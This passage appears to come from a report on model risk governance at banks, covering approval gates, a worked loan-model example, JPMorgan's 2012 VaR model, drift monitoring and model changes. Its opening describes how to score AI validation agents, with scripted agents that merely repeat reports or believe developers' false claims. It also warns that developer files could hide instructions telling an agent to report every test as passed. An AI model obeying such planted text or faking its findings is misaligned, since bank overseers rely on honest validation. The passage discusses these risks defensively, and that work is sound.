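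The proposed solution is to build the automatic workflow first and keep it running on its own for comparison. An agent then gets credit for detecting a fault only if the workflow hasn't already reported it. If a new automatic test could catch something the agent found, the agent still gets credit for the discovery, and the bank adds that test before the next round.

To test this scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of an artificial credit scorecard and planted five faults in them. The automatic workflow reported three. One was a rule that put borrowers using exactly 80% of their credit limit in the wrong band, which understated their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. The bank would have refused these borrowers anyway, so a test that compared only decisions would have missed the error. The workflow missed a calibration fault in one group of borrowers, which had 45 defaults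 against 20 expected. The developer's note had called the calibration acceptable. The workflow also missed that a study of district data lacked evidence on how the variable affected different groups.

Five simple scripts then stood in for agents. One gave ideal answers, and four had a deliberate flaw.

| Script | Share of all faults found | Faults found beyond the workflow's | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
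| Gives ideal answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Flags harmless differences | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms out of 14 |
| Believes the developers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Accepted all 3 false claims |

The workflow had already found all three faults for which the four flawed scripts got credit. The scripts still look equally good by the ordinary measure, and a bank might buy any of them. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automatic calibration check for each group, the score of the script that repeats the report rose to 4 of 5, although the script hadn't changed.

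The experiment tests only the scoring method, since no real agent took part. Ahmadi Achachlouei also designed the scripts and the rules for judging them. It remains unknown how often real agents merely repeat what a workflow has already found. An agent that finds nothing new could still save validators time by explaining faults and drafting text, and the paper measures this benefit separately, in hours. With $100,000 in fixed costs, $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, an agent must save about 67 hours per validation to break even if the bank does 10 validations, or 14 hours if it does 50.

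Under the paper's rules, an agent may never waive a required test or approve a model. It can propose findings and further tests, but people set the severity and close the findings. Software permissions have to enforce these limits, because a trial without violations is weak evidence that the agent will always follow them. If an agent breaks no rules in 12 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. The developers' files are another risk, since one could contain hidden instructions telling the agent to report that every test has passed.

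## The decision to approve, restrict or refuse

The invented bank's model risk committee has a validation report that advises against approving version 1.0 of the loan model. The head of consumer lending wants to launch it anyway, because the trees rank borrowers better than the old scorecard does. The committee can approve the model, refuse it, or approve it for a narrower use than the owner asked for.

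Other people make smaller decisions about a model before the decision to approve, restrict or refuse it, and one more follows before the model goes live. A bank can organize these decisions as gates, which a model passes only after someone with authority has looked at specified evidence.

### Five gates

The invented bank's gates might look like this.

| Gate | Evidence needed | Who decides | Possible outcomes | What software blocks until then |
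|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Purpose, owner, provisional tier | Head of model risk | Go ahead, change the purpose, stop | Opening a project for the model |
| Data | A completed request for each source | Data owners, with legal and privacy staff | Approve, approve with conditions, refuse | Access to the data |
| Development complete | Development document, summary, tests, model file | Owner | Submit, keep working, abandon | Booking a validation |
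| Validation complete | Validation report and the owner's replies | Model risk committee | Approve, restrict, refuse | Copying the model to the release area |
| Release | Proof that the committee's conditions are in place | Head of lending technology, after a validator confirms | Switch on, delay, return to the committee | Live applications reaching the model |

Stopping a model wastes more work at each gate. Turning down an idea loses only an afternoon's work on a form. By the fourth gate, data scientists have worked on the model for months, and the marketing department may have booked a campaign around it. Awkward questions about purpose and consent therefore belong at the first two gates, where a refusal still wastes little work.

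The owner decides alone at the third gate, but can only send the model to people who may reject it, so the gate is less lax than it looks. It mainly stops validators from starting work on an incomplete file.

### The same gates in commercial software

IBM's *watsonx.governance Model Risk Governance (MRG) workflows* (2025) lists ready-made approval workflows in the company's governance product. A user first submits a method as either a "model" or a "non model", and an approver can overrule that choice. A use case request for the idea follows. A second workflow covers development, the assignment of a validator, and validation. After validation, a third workflow begins, in which an AI committee decides whether to approve deployment.

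IBM's *Process flow for use cases in watsonx.governance on AWS* (2024) describes how customers who build models in Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service, request approval for a use case. The user describes the proposed use, and the request's status becomes "Proposed". When the user submits the request, the status changes to "Awaiting Use Case Approval". An approver gives initial approval and returns the request so that the user can add information. After the user resubmits it, the approver accepts or rejects it, and other departments then review it. If they agree, the status becomes "Approved for Development". The software creates a place in SageMaker for the model's versions only after this approval.

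This stops a team from registering a model without permission, but a data scientist could still build one elsewhere and ask for approval afterwards. A bank that wants a firmer barrier has to put it at release or at the data gate, since nobody can fit a model without data.

IBM's predefined process also has weaknesses. The requester selects which departments need to review the use case, so at the invented bank, the head of consumer lending could leave out compliance, perhaps by oversight. It would be safer for the bank to set the list of departments in advance for each tier and purpose. According to IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases*, users can also change a use case's status by hand, for example to "Awaiting development" if they need no further approval. For customers who want an even simpler process, IBM suggests sending the approver a link and getting sign-off by email.

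These options are reasonable for a small firm with a few minor models. They also mean that a bank can have approval software that doesn't block the release of unapproved models. An auditor could check for this by registering a harmless dummy model, leaving it unapproved, and trying to release it.

### Suitability and risk rating

In Canada, OSFI describes two parts of an approval decision. The approver judges whether the model is suitable for its intended use. The approver also confirms the model's risk rating and the assessment of residual risk, which is the risk left after the firm has applied its controls.

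It makes sense to settle the rating first, because the rating determines who can approve the model. At the invented bank, the chief risk officer approves middle-tier models and the committee approves top-tier ones. If the chief risk officer finds that a supposedly middle-tier model belongs in the top tier, the committee has to make the decision, however good the model is.

Whether a model is suitable depends on its use. Version 1.0 ranks borrowers well, but its estimates of the probability of default are about a fifth too low. It would be suitable for sorting applications so that loan officers read the riskiest first, because that requires only the ranking. The head of consumer lending wants to refuse every applicant with an estimate of 8% or more, which requires the estimates themselves to be accurate.

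OSFI allows a firm to approve a model with known weaknesses if the firm takes steps to compensate for them. It might narrow the model's scope, make its estimates more conservative, set aside capital for possible losses, or prepare a contingency plan. OSFI also allows approval if the people involved can justify using the model despite its weaknesses. This alternative is lenient, because a justification does not reduce the risk. A committee that relies on one should at least record who made the argument and what would prove it wrong.

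### Three options for the loan model

The validators' sample of 20,000 later loans, ten months of lending, gives the committee an idea of what is at stake. The model failed to predict 200 of the defaults. If each of those borrowers owed $10,000 and the bank lost 60% of it, the cost is

200 × $10,000 × 0.60 = $1.2 million.

The bank would not have budgeted for this loss. But refusing the model would not prevent all of it, because the bank approved the same borrowers when it was using the old scorecard.

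If the bank had refused the riskiest fifth of the loans, using the tree model would have avoided 45 more defaults than using the scorecard. At $6,000 per default, that would have saved $270,000. The committee can compare its options over the same ten months of lending.

| Decision | Loans covered | Unbudgeted losses | Savings compared with the scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | None from this model | None |
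| Approve for 10% of applications | 2,000 | $120,000 | $27,000 |
| Approve in full | 20,000 | $1.2 million | $270,000 |

Suppose the developers need three months to restore the missing loans and refit the model. During that time, full approval would expose the bank to $360,000 of unbudgeted losses, and approval for 10% would expose it to $36,000. If the bank refused approval, it would give up $81,000 in savings.

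This table omits the effects on applicants. When validators tested 200 refusals, the main stated reason appeared to be wrong in 30 of them, or 15%. The bank receives about 25,000 applications in three months. If it refuses half, then at that rate full approval could produce about 1,900 inaccurate notices, and the 10% option about 190. The duty to give accurate reasons has no exemption for small trials, so the developers have to correct the reasons before the bank uses the model to refuse anyone.

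The difference in approval rates between two groups is harder to judge. If a fifth of applicants belong to the group with the 45% approval rate, a 10% trial would cover 500 of them in three months and approve 225. At the other group's 60% rate, it would approve 300. The unexplained gap would therefore affect about 75 people in the trial, compared with 750 under full approval. Refusal would keep the old scorecard in use, so the committee should ask for the same figures for that scorecard before treating refusal as the fair choice. If the ratio between the two groups' approval rates is 0.70 under the old scorecard, compared with 0.75 under the new model, keeping the old one would be worse for the group with the lower rate.

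Full approval is clearly wrong on these numbers, but the choice between refusal and a restricted trial is closer. Refusal follows the validators' advice and costs the bank little. The financial case for the trial is weak, because using the model for a tenth of applications yields only a tenth of the savings. A three-month trial also cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low, since defaults take up to 12 months to appear.

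The trial could show whether the live system feeds the model correct data and whether loan officers follow its warnings. The bank could check the data more safely by scoring live applications without using the results, but that wouldn't show how officers behave when the estimates affect lending decisions. A committee that expects to use the refitted model on every application might accept a small, controlled risk to find that out.

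### The decision record

Suppose the committee chooses the trial. Under its rules, developers should fix a high-severity finding before a model goes live, so the committee also has to grant an exception. Its record might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted approval, March 8, 2027 |
| Model | Personal-loan default model, version 1.0, with the hashes of the model, preparation code and settings |
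| Risk tier | Top tier, confirmed |
| Residual risk | High; acceptable only within the limits below |
| Approved use | Personal loans up to $40,000, for 10% of applications, which software selects at random |
| Uses not allowed | All those listed in the one-page summary; any share above 10% |
| Before release | Developers correct the reasons for refusals. Validators repeat their test on 200 new cases and accept the result |
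| During use | Refuse at an estimate of 6.4%, not 8%. Budget for 1.25 times the predicted defaults |
| Exception | Release with one high finding open: the data omits loans sold to collectors |
| Reason for the exception | To test the live system and staff's use of it before the refitted version is ready |
| Owner of the exception | Head of consumer lending |
| To remove the 10% limit | Refit on complete data. Predicted and actual defaults must differ by no more than 0.5 percentage points on at least 8,000 loans made since November 2025. Explain the approval ratio of 0.75 |
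| Expiry | June 7, 2027. The lending system then returns all applications to the old scorecard |
| Evidence | Fixed copies of the development document, validation report and owner's replies |
| Vote | Four to one. The head of compliance would have refused the model until all high findings were closed |

The lower cutoff reduces the risk from the missing loans. Actual defaults were 1.25 times the predicted number, so an estimate of 6.4% corresponds to a true risk of about 8%. This correction may not be enough, because the complete data for 2023 and 2024 has a default rate of 6% instead of 5%. That is a good reason to keep the trial small.

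Each condition needs a test that someone outside the committee can apply. If the condition were only "improve calibration", the developers and validators would be arguing in June about whether the improvement was enough. With 8,000 loans and a default rate of 5%, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, so the 0.5-point limit allows for about two standard errors.

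Software selects the applications at random because branch managers might otherwise send the model only easy cases. The dissenting vote is also useful because, if the trial goes badly, an auditor can see that someone raised the problem and how the majority answered it.

### Exceptions and urgent use

A bank can safely make an exception to its own process if it limits what could go wrong and makes someone responsible for ending the exception. The exception needs an individual owner, because a task that belongs to a whole department is easy to postpone. It needs a stated reason, so that the approver can tell when the reason no longer applies. Limits on customers, loan amounts or transactions cap the harm. The exception also needs an expiry date to force a new decision, because a temporary permission can otherwise last as long as the model does.

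The expiry date works best if something happens automatically on that day. At the invented bank, the bank returns to the old scorecard unless the committee acts. Sending the owner a reminder would be less reliable, because the owner has the most to lose if the bank stops using the model.

Someone other than the owner has to grant the exception, and that person should be senior enough for the model's tier. OSFI expects the risk rating to determine who may approve both models and exemptions.

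The US Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. In its view, sound practice in that case is to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected by them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. It does not define "urgent" or set a maximum period for using a model before validation is complete, so a bank has to do both in its own policy.

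Suppose criminals start using a new trick to empty customers' accounts, and a bank is losing $50,000 a week. Its analysts have a model that would catch about 60% of the fraudulent payments, but validation will take six weeks. Waiting would cost the bank about $180,000 in fraud the model would have prevented. During those six weeks, the bank could let the model hold suspicious payments for two hours while staff call the customer, but not close accounts. If the model is wrong, some customers will have a payment delayed and get an annoying call, but the bank can undo most of the harm.

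The loan model is poorly suited to early use. Missing the campaign date would be inconvenient, but the bank chose that date itself. The bank can't take back a loan once the borrower has spent the money, and it may never find out which refusals were mistakes. Before allowing early use, a committee should check who or what set the deadline and whether the bank could reverse the model's mistakes.

### How JPMorgan approved its 2012 model

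In late January 2012, JPMorgan approved a value-at-risk model for its Chief Investment Office, whose head of credit and equity trading had asked for one that would give lower figures. A year later, the bank published a management task force's investigation. The managers were reviewing their own firm, so their account calls for caution, but much of what they reported embarrassed the bank. A board committee with its own lawyers and expert adviser agreed with the substance of the report, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the securities regulator.

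The people who should have resisted were poorly placed to do so. The investment office's risk committee met infrequently, and some of its risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, according to a summary of the report in CFO, a publication for finance executives. The office's new chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

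Senior management added to the pressure, probably without intending to. The bank was over its firmwide value-at-risk (VaR) limit. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update*, a set of slides, states that management temporarily raised the limit "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. The bank was therefore counting on a model it was not yet using. If the reviewers had refused the model, management would have had to extend the higher limit or make the traders cut their positions. The temporary limit was an exception of the kind described above, but it depended on approval from reviewers who were supposed to be free to refuse.

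The reviewers called the staff's process of calculating value at risk on spreadsheets "error prone", CFO reports. The bank was meant to automate the calculations but never upgraded its systems to do so. The Model Review Group had approved the model with questions about its operation still open, and nothing prevented the investment office from using it before anyone answered them.

One of the spreadsheets divided by a sum where it should have divided by an average, according to Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies. For example, if a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is 1 percentage point and the average is 2.5%, so the relative change is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. Dividing by the sum gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved every result. This made prices look half as volatile as the correct formula would have shown, and lowered the estimate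 of possible losses.

The formula error probably explains only part of the 50% fall in the portfolio's reported risk. Management had expected the new method itself to give a lower figure, which may have made the error harder to notice because a large drop looked like success. A reviewer who had worked through one row of the spreadsheet by hand would probably have found it.

The validation gate worked in part, because reviewers identified the spreadsheets as a risk but missed the formula error. Approval failed because the bank let the model through without making automation a condition of use. The bank also had no effective release gate to check whether the live calculation was reliable. A deadline for automation after launch would have done little good, because the office had accumulated the vast majority of its positions by March 23, less than two months after the approval, according to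 JPMorgan Chase's slides.

The board committee later recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on significant model risks, model approvals, and breaches of major risk limits, and that internal audit cover risk management more systematically. Directors would have found it hard to ignore a report that an "error prone" spreadsheet was being used to control a huge portfolio. For the invented bank, a useful report to the board would list every model in use with an unmet condition, how long the condition has been open, and how much business depends on the model.

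### Is approval too slow?

Model builders often complain that approval takes too long and that teams find ways around it as a result. There seem to be no published measurements of how long banks take to approve a model or how much time they lose at each gate. The complaint is still plausible. Kiritz and colleagues give the example of a firm whose validators held up the business, and Australia's supervisor has found staff using AI outside approved controls. IBM's product even has a separate library for "discovered AI", also called shadow AI.

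Approval can be slow even when each department usually finishes its review on time. In IBM's predefined workflow, every department must finish its review before anyone can approve the use case. Suppose five departments review a proposal at the same time, and each finishes within two weeks 90% of the time. If their delays are unrelated, all five will finish within two weeks only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Removing one department that has nothing to add would raise that to 66%.

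A team that asks for a faster decision should estimate the cost of waiting. For the loan model, each month of delay forgoes about $27,000 in savings compared with the scorecard, but launching version 1.0 in full would expose the bank to about $120,000 of unbudgeted losses a month. The logistic regression that the validators built would have achieved most of the savings, so a team in a hurry could ask to use that instead. It would need its own validation, but reviewers could check its formula much faster than several hundred trees.

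Tiering is the main reply to the complaint. Suppose the invented bank's validators can complete 50 full validations a year, but its staff propose 60 models a year. The backlog grows by 10 a year, so after two years a new proposal waits nearly five months behind 20 others. If half of the 60 proposals are low-tier and need only a tenth of the work, the year's work falls to the equivalent of 33 full validations. The validators then have more time for models like the loan model.

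A bank can also approve a category of models in advance. The invented bank's committee might give standing approval to staffing forecasts that use already approved data, run in the bank's standard software, and have no effect on any customer's account. An owner would register a new forecast and answer a few questions, and software would approve it the same day if the answers met those conditions. IBM's *Model Lifecycle Governance* describes gates with either manual or automated approvals. The committee should limit how many models each standing approval can cover and have auditors check a sample, because owners will be tempted to describe their models in whatever way gets quick approval.

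If normal approval takes five months and an urgent exception takes two days, staff will label many ordinary projects urgent. Banks need to watch for this, for example by counting how many models go live under exceptions and how many of those exceptions they renew. A rising number might mean that committees are too lenient or that the normal process is too slow to use. To tell which, a bank can compare the dates on which each model entered and left each approval stage. If most of the time passes while validators wait for missing documents, hiring more validators won't help much.

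## Release, monitoring, changes and retirement

The invented bank's committee has approved version 1.0 of the loan model for 10% of applications. Engineers still have to connect it to the live lending system, where even a model that did well in validation can produce wrong results.

### Checks at release

A validator confirms that the released version is the approved one by comparing the hashes of the installed files with those in the committee's record. Identical files can still produce different results on another machine, for example if its software handles missing values differently, so the validator also runs 500 old applications through the live system and checks that the estimates match those from validation.

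Testing with old applications checks the calculation but not the data that arrives with new ones. OSFI expects production data to be consistent with the data developers used. Suppose one field counts the months since an applicant last missed a payment, and is blank for people who never missed one. If the live connection to the credit bureau turns blanks into zeros, the model will treat the most reliable applicants as if they had missed a payment this month. An engineer can catch this by comparing each field with the development data. If 5% of past applicants had a zero in this field and 65% of today's applicants do, the connection is almost certainly the cause.

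In SS1/23, the PRA (2023) expects firms to verify a model's inputs and calculations as well as the reports based on its output. For example, a correct estimate of 0.07 would mislead a loan officer if the screen showed it as "0.07%" instead of "7%".

The committee's conditions need testing too. The trial's cutoff is an estimated risk of 6.4%, so an engineer can submit a dummy application with a risk of 7% and check that the system refuses it. The software should also send no more than 10% of applications to the model, selected at random, which is about 830 of the 8,300 or so the bank receives each month. The count would rarely differ from 830 by more than about 80 by chance, so a count of 1,000 would suggest that the limit isn't working.

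The bank also needs a rollback plan for returning to the old scorecard if something goes wrong. The plan should name the people who can order a rollback, including someone on duty at weekends, and specify what happens to applications in progress. The engineers should rehearse it before launch, because the old scorecard may no longer work if someone has disconnected its data. Rolling back doesn't undo decisions the bank has already made, so staff need a way to find everyone the faulty version refused and reconsider their applications.

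### Inputs, outcomes, overrides and use

After release, the bank monitors the data going into the model, what borrowers later do, how often staff overrule the model, and who uses it and for what purpose. SS1/23 lets owners, users or developers do this work, but the PRA expects someone independent to review their reports.

Software can check inputs every day for missing or impossible values and sudden shifts. Full outcomes take a year to arrive. Until then, the bank can count borrowers who miss one of their first three payments and compare the count with that for earlier borrowers at the same stage. This is a rough guide, since some people miss a first payment only because they set up the transfer wrongly.

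Overrides can show whether staff have useful information that the model lacks. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, and the model estimates their average risk of default at 12%, or 24 defaults. If only 10 default, the officers are probably using such information, and the developers should find out what it is. If 25 default, the officers' judgment has added nothing, and the bank has made 200 loans it considers too risky.

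The lending system can detect misuse by recording the department, product and amount for each request. It should block a request from the small-business desk or for a $60,000 loan, because either is outside the approved use. The PRA also expects firms to assess whether any use beyond the intended purpose has given acceptable results. If the small-business desk has already scored 400 shopkeepers, it is worth checking how well they repaid, although good results wouldn't amount to approval. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to analyze the new use and its limitations and to review the existing controls.

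### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to measure whether the people a model scores have changed. Staff divide scores into bands and compare the share of people in each band now with the share when developers built the model. The formula is

PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the invented bank expected 50% of applicants in its low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and finds 40%, 30% and 30%.

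| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.063 |

No band's contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The high-risk band contributes more than the low-risk band because it is smaller, so a change of ten percentage points is larger relative to its size.

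By custom, a bank takes no action if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. The invented bank would therefore do nothing, although the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half. If the three bands have default rates of 1%, 4% and 12%, the average default risk among applicants has risen from 4.1% to 5.2%.

The thresholds come from an example in a 1994 book by Lewis and aren't linked to any particular amount of harm, according to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). They also ignore sample size. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Real World Data Science, 2026) says most credit teams still act on the index as if it were exact, although a week with few applications can push it over a threshold.

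Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several situations. With 50 people in ten equal bands and no change in the population, the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples. With 100 people, it did so in fewer than 1%. When the population had shifted, with a true index of 0.10, the measured index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 people but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the result for samples of 500 as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That seems a little unfair, because the customary rule calls for an investigation at 0.10 and a rebuild only at 0.25. The false alarms in small samples are a more serious problem.

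A statistical test is an alternative to fixed thresholds. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of people approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. With three bands, the product should exceed about 6 only 5% of the time. An index of 0.063 gives a product of about 3 for 50 applicants, which could easily be chance. For a month's 8,300 applicants, the same index gives about 520, which is too large to be chance.

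This test has the opposite weakness: with enough people, it detects changes that don't matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard statistical test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a change this large would be very unlikely by chance alone, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of it.

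Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first decide how far any band's share may move, then test whether the shift exceeds that limit. They also show that if no share moves by more than the limit, the average default rate can change by at most the limit multiplied by the sum of the bands' default rates. For the invented bank, those rates add up to 17%. To keep the change in the average default rate within half a percentage point, it could set the limit at about three points (0.5 ÷ 0.17). The ten-point shifts in the example are far above that.

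No version of the index can detect a change in how people with the same score behave. If the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20% but defaults rise by half in every band, the index is zero while average risk goes from 4.1% to about 6.2%. A rise in interest rates could cause this. Shifts can also offset one another. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two attributes that change in opposite directions, leaving the average estimated risk about the same, so banks should calculate the index for each important input as well as for the score.

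A high index can also be a false alarm. If a new lender checks everyone's credit file before a marketing campaign, every applicant gains an extra credit inquiry, and a model that counts inquiries will rate them all as riskier. Du Pisanie and colleagues give this as an example of the measurement changing while the customers stay the same. The bank therefore has to investigate a high index before it adjusts anything.

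### Limits, frequency and fallback models

At its October 2025 meetings with chief risk officers, the PRA reported that firms often set monitoring frequency by tier, but that their policies generally lacked numerical limits. Without such limits, the head of consumer lending can describe almost any result as normal. The invented bank might set these limits.

| Measure | Checked | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
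| Missing values in any input | Daily | 2% above the development data | Engineers investigate; at 10%, return to the scorecard |
| Share of applicants in each band | Monthly | Three-point shift | Developers explain it within two weeks |
| Predicted and actual defaults, over six months of loans | Monthly | Gap of 0.5 points | New validation |
| Refusals that officers reverse | Monthly | 5% | A validator reads 50 of the files |
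| Requests outside the approved use | Daily | One | Block it and tell the owner |

The PRA also considers current monitoring of AI models too infrequent. It warned that six months between checks may be too long for a dynamic model, which recalibrates itself as new data arrives. The loan model doesn't recalibrate itself, but the number of decisions it makes is also a reason to check it often. If the refitted version takes over all lending, it will make about 50,000 decisions in six months and about 8,300 in one month. A fault that wrongly refuses 2% of applicants would affect about 1,000 people before a six-monthly check found it, or about 170 before a monthly check did.

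Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the bank runs 20 statistical tests a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can expect 12 false alarms a year, compared with two if it runs the same tests every six months. Staff who investigate a dozen harmless shifts may not take the next alarm seriously. Monthly checks don't make default data arrive sooner, so they are most useful for monitoring inputs, overrides and misuse.

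Poor testing during development, the cause the PRA gives, only partly explains deteriorating performance, since no test on loans from 2023 and 2024 could have shown how the model would do in a recession.

Some models may deteriorate too quickly for developers to repair them in time. The PRA suggests that firms consider having approved fallback or challenger models ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch that stops the model immediately. The invented bank's fallback is the old scorecard, and the validators' logistic regression could become another if the committee approved it. But both depend on the credit bureau, so neither would help if the bureau's data were wrong. The bank would then have to review applications by hand. At about 270 applications a day and half an hour each, that would take 17 officers working full time. A kill switch is therefore of little use unless the bank has also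 planned how to handle applications once the model is off.

Under the PRA's SS1/23, a bank that keeps using a model that has persistently breached its limits should treat this as a temporary exception and have senior management's support.

### When a change needs new approval

A bank may fix a failing model by recalibrating it, which means adjusting its estimates to recent outcomes, or by redeveloping it, which means choosing the method and inputs afresh. Either way, the new version differs from the one the committee approved, so the bank needs a rule for deciding which changes are material, meaning large enough to need a new validation and approval.

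EU rules, for example, divide changes to models that calculate capital into three classes. A bank needs its supervisor's permission for a material change, must give at least two months' notice of an intermediate one, and reports a minor one afterwards. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA) proposed moving many changes out of the material class. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) explains that the number of requests for permission had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models.

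Under the draft, which needs the European Commission's endorsement, completely redeveloping a model would always be material, and so would fundamentally changing the definition of default or the way a model quantifies risk. Adding an input, or recalibrating after improving the data, would normally need only advance notice, but it would be material if it reduced the bank's risk-weighted assets, and therefore its required capital, by more than a set threshold. The EBA is guarding against changes that make a bank look safer, like the one JPMorgan's traders wanted in 2012.

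These rules don't cover the invented loan model, because it plays no part in calculating capital, but the bank can use a similar scheme.

| Class | Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Material | New method, new input, new definition of default, or use for another product | New validation and committee approval |
| Intermediate | Refit with the same method and inputs, with different decisions for under 2% of applicants | A validator checks it before release |
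| Minor | Faster server that gives identical estimates | Engineers record it, and validators check a sample later |

When a bank refits a model, it should count the decisions that change as well as compare average estimates. Suppose that, of 10,000 applicants, the new version approves 300 whom the old version refused and refuses 300 whom the old version approved. The approval rate is the same, and the average estimate may be too, but 6% of applicants get a different decision.

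Small changes can also add up. Suppose the bank treats a change of more than 0.25 percentage points in the average estimate as material, and each monthly refit lowers the average by 0.1 points. No single refit is material, but after a year the average has fallen from 4.0% to 2.8% without anyone validating the result. The bank can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one the committee approved instead of last month's. The total change would then exceed the limit at the third refit.

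Some firms told the PRA that retesting a model after every automatic recalibration would take too much computing power. The PRA dropped its separate expectation for models that recalibrate automatically, but still expects firms to control the risk that small changes accumulate. For material changes, including ones that build up over time in a dynamic model, firms should compare the model's outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes.

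ECB (2026) is stricter about machine learning in capital models. Banks may not split a material change into smaller ones. For models that update themselves, monitoring should show when a series of minor changes has become material, and the system should prevent material changes from taking effect automatically. The ECB also generally expects banks to treat a move from a traditional model to machine learning as a material change.

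A model may need a new validation even if its code has not changed. The reasons OSFI lists include changes in data, breaches of performance limits, scheduled reviews and changes to supporting operational components. For example, moving to a new database could alter how the system stores missing values, though a bank might not think of the move as a change to its loan model. If the bank bought the model from a supplier, the supplier may make such changes without telling the bank.

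### Overlays

An overlay is a manual adjustment to a model's output. The committee has already applied one to the loan model by requiring the bank to budget for 1.25 times the predicted defaults. Overlays are useful when the data don't yet reflect a recent event. If a region's largest employer announces that it will close, the bank can raise its estimates for borrowers there the same week.

Overlays can also hide a failing model. Suppose the bank keeps version 1.0 for three years and increases the overlay each time defaults rise.

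| Year | Model's estimate | Overlay | Reported estimate | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | × 1.25 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | × 1.50 | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | × 1.75 | 7.0% | 6.9% |

The model's own estimate hasn't moved while defaults have risen by more than a third, so the accuracy of the final forecast comes from the overlays people have added. A committee that sees only the last two columns would think the model was excellent. The PRA therefore expects firms to present results both with and without overlays.

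A single multiplier also can't correct errors that differ between groups. For borrowers with short credit histories, multiplying the predicted default rate of 4.5% by 1.25 gives 5.6%, still well below the 7.0% default rate in the developers' test. It also raises estimates for the other borrowers, whose risk the model already slightly overstated.

SS1/23 calls for a written reason for each overlay, a method of calculating it, and criteria for reducing or removing it. The PRA also expects firms to consider whether a large overlay, or one that recurs for the same limitation, means the model is flawed. The owner of any other model that uses the adjusted estimates has to know about the overlay. Otherwise the finance department might add a second 25% for the same missing loans, and the bank would budget for about 56% more defaults than the model predicted.

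### Retirement

A bank may retire a model because it keeps breaching its limits, because staff override it too often, or because the product it served no longer exists. OSFI expects firms to warn everyone affected and to watch for effects on other systems afterwards.

Finding everyone affected by retiring a model can be difficult. The register should list the other models that depend on it, but someone may also have copied its estimates into a spreadsheet. The bank can check which programs and people requested estimates over the past year. A shorter period could miss a report that the finance department produces once a year.

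The invented bank can't fully retire its old scorecard when the refitted loan model replaces it, because the scorecard is the fallback. The scorecard still needs an owner, working data and occasional tests. If nobody maintains it, the bank may discover only when the refitted model fails that the scorecard no longer runs or that its estimates are years out of date.

Once a model is no longer needed even as a fallback, the bank should keep enough to reconstruct its past decisions. That means keeping the model file, data preparation code, settings, software versions, validation reports, approvals, monitoring results and a log of decisions. For capital models that use machine learning, the ECB expects banks to store any random seeds used in training and, in some cases, the exact order of the training records, since either can change the result.

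Neither OSFI nor the PRA sets a fixed retention period for these records. If the invented bank makes five-year loans, a borrower could dispute a decision long after the model is retired, so the bank should keep the records at least until borrowers have repaid the final loans and the time for complaints has passed. Training data is harder to keep because it contains personal information. The bank approved keeping its loan history for seven years. After that it may have to delete that data, and nobody could then rebuild the model from scratch. The bank can still keep the model file and use it to rerun any old application it has kept.

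The register should also record why the bank retired the model. The PRA points out that the reason can help developers improve later models.

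## Bought-in models, generative AI and agents

The invented bank built its own loan model, so its validators could inspect the training data and rerun the code. They usually can't do either with a model the bank buys or rents. Language models make this more common because few banks could afford to train a large one.

### What the vendor keeps to itself

Suppose the invented bank licenses a model that scores card payments for fraud. The vendor trained it on payments from dozens of other banks and treats the code and data as trade secrets. The validators found the gap in the loan data by checking the data against the bank's own ledger, but they have nothing to check the vendor's data against.

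In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve still considers it important for the bank's staff or outsiders to validate a vendor's model. Sound practice includes learning how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The bank then monitors whether the model stays accurate and suits its purpose, and documents and justifies any changes that adapt it to the bank's needs. A Canadian firm also needs the model's data sources and limitations for its register under E-23. If the vendor won't disclose them, the firm can at least record that it asked.

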